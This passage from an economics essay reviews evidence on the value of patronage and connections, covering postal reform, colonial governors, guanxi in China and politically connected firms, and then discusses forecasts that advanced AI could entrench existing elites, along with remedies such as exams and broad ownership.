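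Post offices improved more. According to the American Economic Association's article, Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found that delivery errors fell by roughly 20% in cities where the reform applied, compared with other cities. Most of the gain came from lower turnover, not from better recruits as they had expected. Politicians had previously replaced clerks and carriers after each election. The Act gave staff no general protection from dismissal, but politicians who couldn't choose the replacements had less reason to fire anyone. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, also found signs that partisan local newspapers declined in the reformed cities, which hints that patronage had funded political activity well beyond the post office.

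### Colonial governors and their patrons

The British Empire provides a cleaner measure of what a connection to a superior was worth. Until 1930 one minister, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, could appoint whomever he liked as a colonial governor. A reform that year gave much of the decision to an independent board. In Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu summarises a study of every governor in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite schools or universities.

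Before 1930, connected governors earned 10% more. Each governorship had a fixed salary, so they earned more by being posted to better colonies, which were larger, closer to London and less deadly for settlers. After 1930 the gap disappeared, and r_c in the wage equation fell from about 0.10 to zero, although a governor's work had not changed and no machine had taken over any of it.

Governors served fixed six-year terms, but ministers could change during a term, so the same governor in the same colony could be connected to the minister one year and not the next. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) found that governors raised 4% less revenue in the years when they were connected, mainly because they gave settlers more tax exemptions, and that they also invested less. This gap in performance also disappeared after 1930, so friendship with the minister apparently made governors careless only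 while the minister could reward them. The Colonial Office ended favouritism by taking away the minister's power to choose, whereas the fruit farm did it by giving managers a bonus.

A companion paper by Xu found that countries that had spent longer under connected governors before 1930 collect less tax today, but that time under connected governors after the reform made no difference. Countries differ in many other ways, so this long-run result is less certain than the one from comparing the same governor at different times.

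### Did personal ties pay less as China's markets grew?

Until the late 1980s, Chinese officials assigned about 95% of urban wage jobs, according to the sociologist Yanjie Bian. China then moved towards a labour market within a generation, and sociologists disagreed about how that affected the value of connections. Victor Nee argued in 1989 that markets would reward education and enterprise and erode the advantages of people with political power. Bian and John Logan replied in 1996, using surveys from the city of Tianjin, that those advantages had persisted.

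Much of the dispute concerned *guanxi*, personal ties that carry an obligation to return favours. Doug Guthrie thought it was losing importance because firms that had to make a profit could not keep practising favouritism. Bian's side could cite *Information and favoritism*, a study by Bian and co-authors, in which 59% of 4,350 wage earners had got their jobs through contacts. Close ties were better than weak ones for getting favours. Information and favours helped equally in matching people to suitable jobs, but favours did more to get people into the best-paid positions.

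Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a 2009 survey to separate having well-placed contacts from using one to get a job. As markets developed, the income associated with merely having such contacts fell, while the return to using them rose. Both sides could therefore have been partly right. When officials allocated housing, jobs and promotions, an influential relative may have helped in many ways without anyone asking. In a market, where people had to hear about vacancies and employers could choose whom to hire, a contact had to pass on news of a job or recommend the applicant.

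China's technology changed enormously over the same years, so its experience does not show that rules matter more than technology. The British and American reforms are better evidence that a rule alone can raise or remove the return to connections, but they concern public jobs, where taxpayers bear the cost of a weak appointment. No comparable estimate exists for a new technology. The nearest study, of computers in West Germany, measured parents' education instead of contacts.

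### What political ties are worth to a firm

Firms can gain from connections to politicians just as workers gain from connections to managers. Lobbyists' fees are only part of what firms pay for these connections, and share prices provide another measure of their value. Ray Fisman showed in 2001 that when rumours spread that Indonesia's president, Suharto, was ill, companies run by people close to him lost value compared with similar companies. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank paper, found that connected firms lost substantial market share after Suharto resigned in 1998, but that competition in manufacturing increased only modestly.

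Many economists thought that such ties mattered less in countries with strong legal systems. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The value of connections in turbulent times*, using the news in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Shares in financial firms already connected to Geithner gained about 6% compared with those of other financial firms on the first full day of trading, and about 12% over ten days. They lost some of this gain in January, when a tax problem threatened the appointment. The results held when the researchers left out Citigroup and the banks whose shares moved with it.

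When Henry Paulson took the same job in 2006, Goldman Sachs, the only connected firm, gained nothing. The researchers argue on VoxEU that a connection was worth more during the crisis because the Treasury had a great deal of money to spend and few limits on how to spend it. Share prices reflect what investors expected, however, and do not show that Geithner favoured anybody.

Italy is an example of how this can affect a whole economy. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, combined records of every private firm and its workers from 1993 to 2014 with a register of about half a million local politicians, many of whom kept ordinary jobs while in office. Market leaders employed more politicians than their direct competitors did, relative to their size, and produced fewer patents. This resembles workers putting less effort into study and more into making connections.

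The researchers tested whether the connection itself mattered by looking at local elections that one side had won by a tiny margin. Firms that employed politicians from the winning side grew more than those that employed politicians from the losing side, but they became no more productive. Wages also rewarded connections. Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power* reports that workers who held office earned considerably more than their co-workers, and that the premium rose with their political rank.

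In the researchers' model, red tape reduces Italy's output by about 4%. Connections raise output by 1.2% by helping some firms get around it, but they lower the present value of output by 3% by protecting established firms from better rivals. Connections were most common in heavily regulated industries. They also spread quickly among large firms after reforms in the early 1990s gave local politicians more power over permits and licences.

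These results suggest that connections to officials might become more valuable if AI makes government decisions more valuable. Suppose a government has 100 permits for data centres, each worth $50 million to the firm that gets it, and 400 equally good firms apply. Forty of them know the officials and have a 60% chance of a permit, which leaves the others with a 21% chance. The connection is worth about $19 million to each firm that has it, and a firm without one could gain by hiring a former official for much less. If the government auctioned the permits, firms would bid close to $50 million and the connection would be worth almost nothing. The same would apply to export licences for AI chips or to computing power that a government reserved for favoured users.

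*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which competition between countries leads governments to give AI companies their own legal regime. Those companies absorb much of the economy, become partners of the security services and can punish a firm by cutting off its access to AI. Connections to the AI companies would then be valuable, as well as connections to the government.

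### Would advanced AI lock in today's elite?

Some writers go further and predict that advanced AI will freeze the social order. In The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from a world in which AI can do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. They argue that money is surprisingly bad at buying results today because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. AI talent would have none of these drawbacks, because anyone with enough computing power could run copies of it. Money would then buy far more, while people who started without it would lose the usual ways of rising, such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery.

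Drago and Laine doubt that governments would reduce the resulting inequality. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. They also argue that states have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that a state which earned its income from AI would have less reason to do so. They call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with countries whose governments depend on oil revenue.

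In the future they describe, powerful people would owe their position to something they or a relative did before the transition, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI. Connections would matter a great deal then, because they could get someone a job or shares in the right company. Afterwards, they would affect little beyond a person's standing among friends and neighbours.

Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, restates the argument in terms of investment. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return, so the relative sizes of fortunes never change. Alexander lists eight reasons for doubt, several of them deliberately far-fetched, such as the rich and the poor settling different planets. One reason holds even if returns are equal, because the distribution stays fixed only if people also save equally. With the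 enormous returns that some expect, someone who invested half of a basic income for a year would end up far richer than a neighbour who spent it all.

Alexander's most practical objection is that voters might tax the rich heavily once the economy no longer depended on their investment, which Alexander thinks quite likely. If taxes held the growth of large fortunes to 5% a year while the economy grew by 7%, their share of total wealth would halve about every 37 years.

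The disagreement is about whether governments would still answer to voters whose work they no longer needed. Drago and Laine think the pressure to do so would fade. Alexander assumes that democratic institutions could survive if nobody was strong enough to overthrow them, and so cares whether AI systems are instructed to obey the government or the company that made them. In Carvalho's scenario, too, the rich would have no reason to support a basic income. But Carvalho gives the example of Japan's samurai, whose position near the top of society did not protect them from losing their place when conscripts with rifles could beat the best swordsmen.

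These are forecasts about an economy that has never existed, so they aren't evidence in the way that the records of governors and clerks are. History can be used to argue for or against them, since earlier elites also expected to last.

### Exams, open hiring and broad ownership

Exams have the best record of reducing the value of connections. If supervised, they may also suit an age of AI better than cover letters do. Nearly 80% of countries already use them to choose some public employees. But the American evidence suggests that they work best when they cover senior posts as well as junior ones, and that they favour people with better schooling. This advantage may be smaller in private firms. David Autor and David Scarborough found in 2008 that when a retailer introduced tests for applicants, the minority share of its hires did not fall.

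Open hiring rules leave the choice to managers but require them to advertise jobs and compare applicants in the same way. The best-known case is American orchestras, whose music directors used to pick players largely from the students of a few teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s orchestras began to advertise vacancies widely, and many asked candidates to play behind a screen. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse concluded in 2000 that the screens explained part of the rise in the number of women hired, though critics have pointed out that the estimates are imprecise. The study measured sex discrimination, and screening may do less against favouritism in jobs where a short test reveals less of what matters than an audition does.

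Governments can also remove some of the decisions that make political ties valuable. The Italian estimates suggest that simplifying permits would benefit the economy more than the help connected firms now get with them. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool because a company with many rivals has less power to grant or refuse access to AI.

Broad ownership would leave hiring as it is but make income depend less on getting hired. Alexander's favourite model was OpenAI's early structure, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to a nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which suggests that a company's own promise is a weak safeguard.

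Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and nobody needs connections to get it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people in work, although more people worked part-time. The payments are usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, too little to replace a wage. In most years since 2016, the state's politicians have paid out less than the original formula required.
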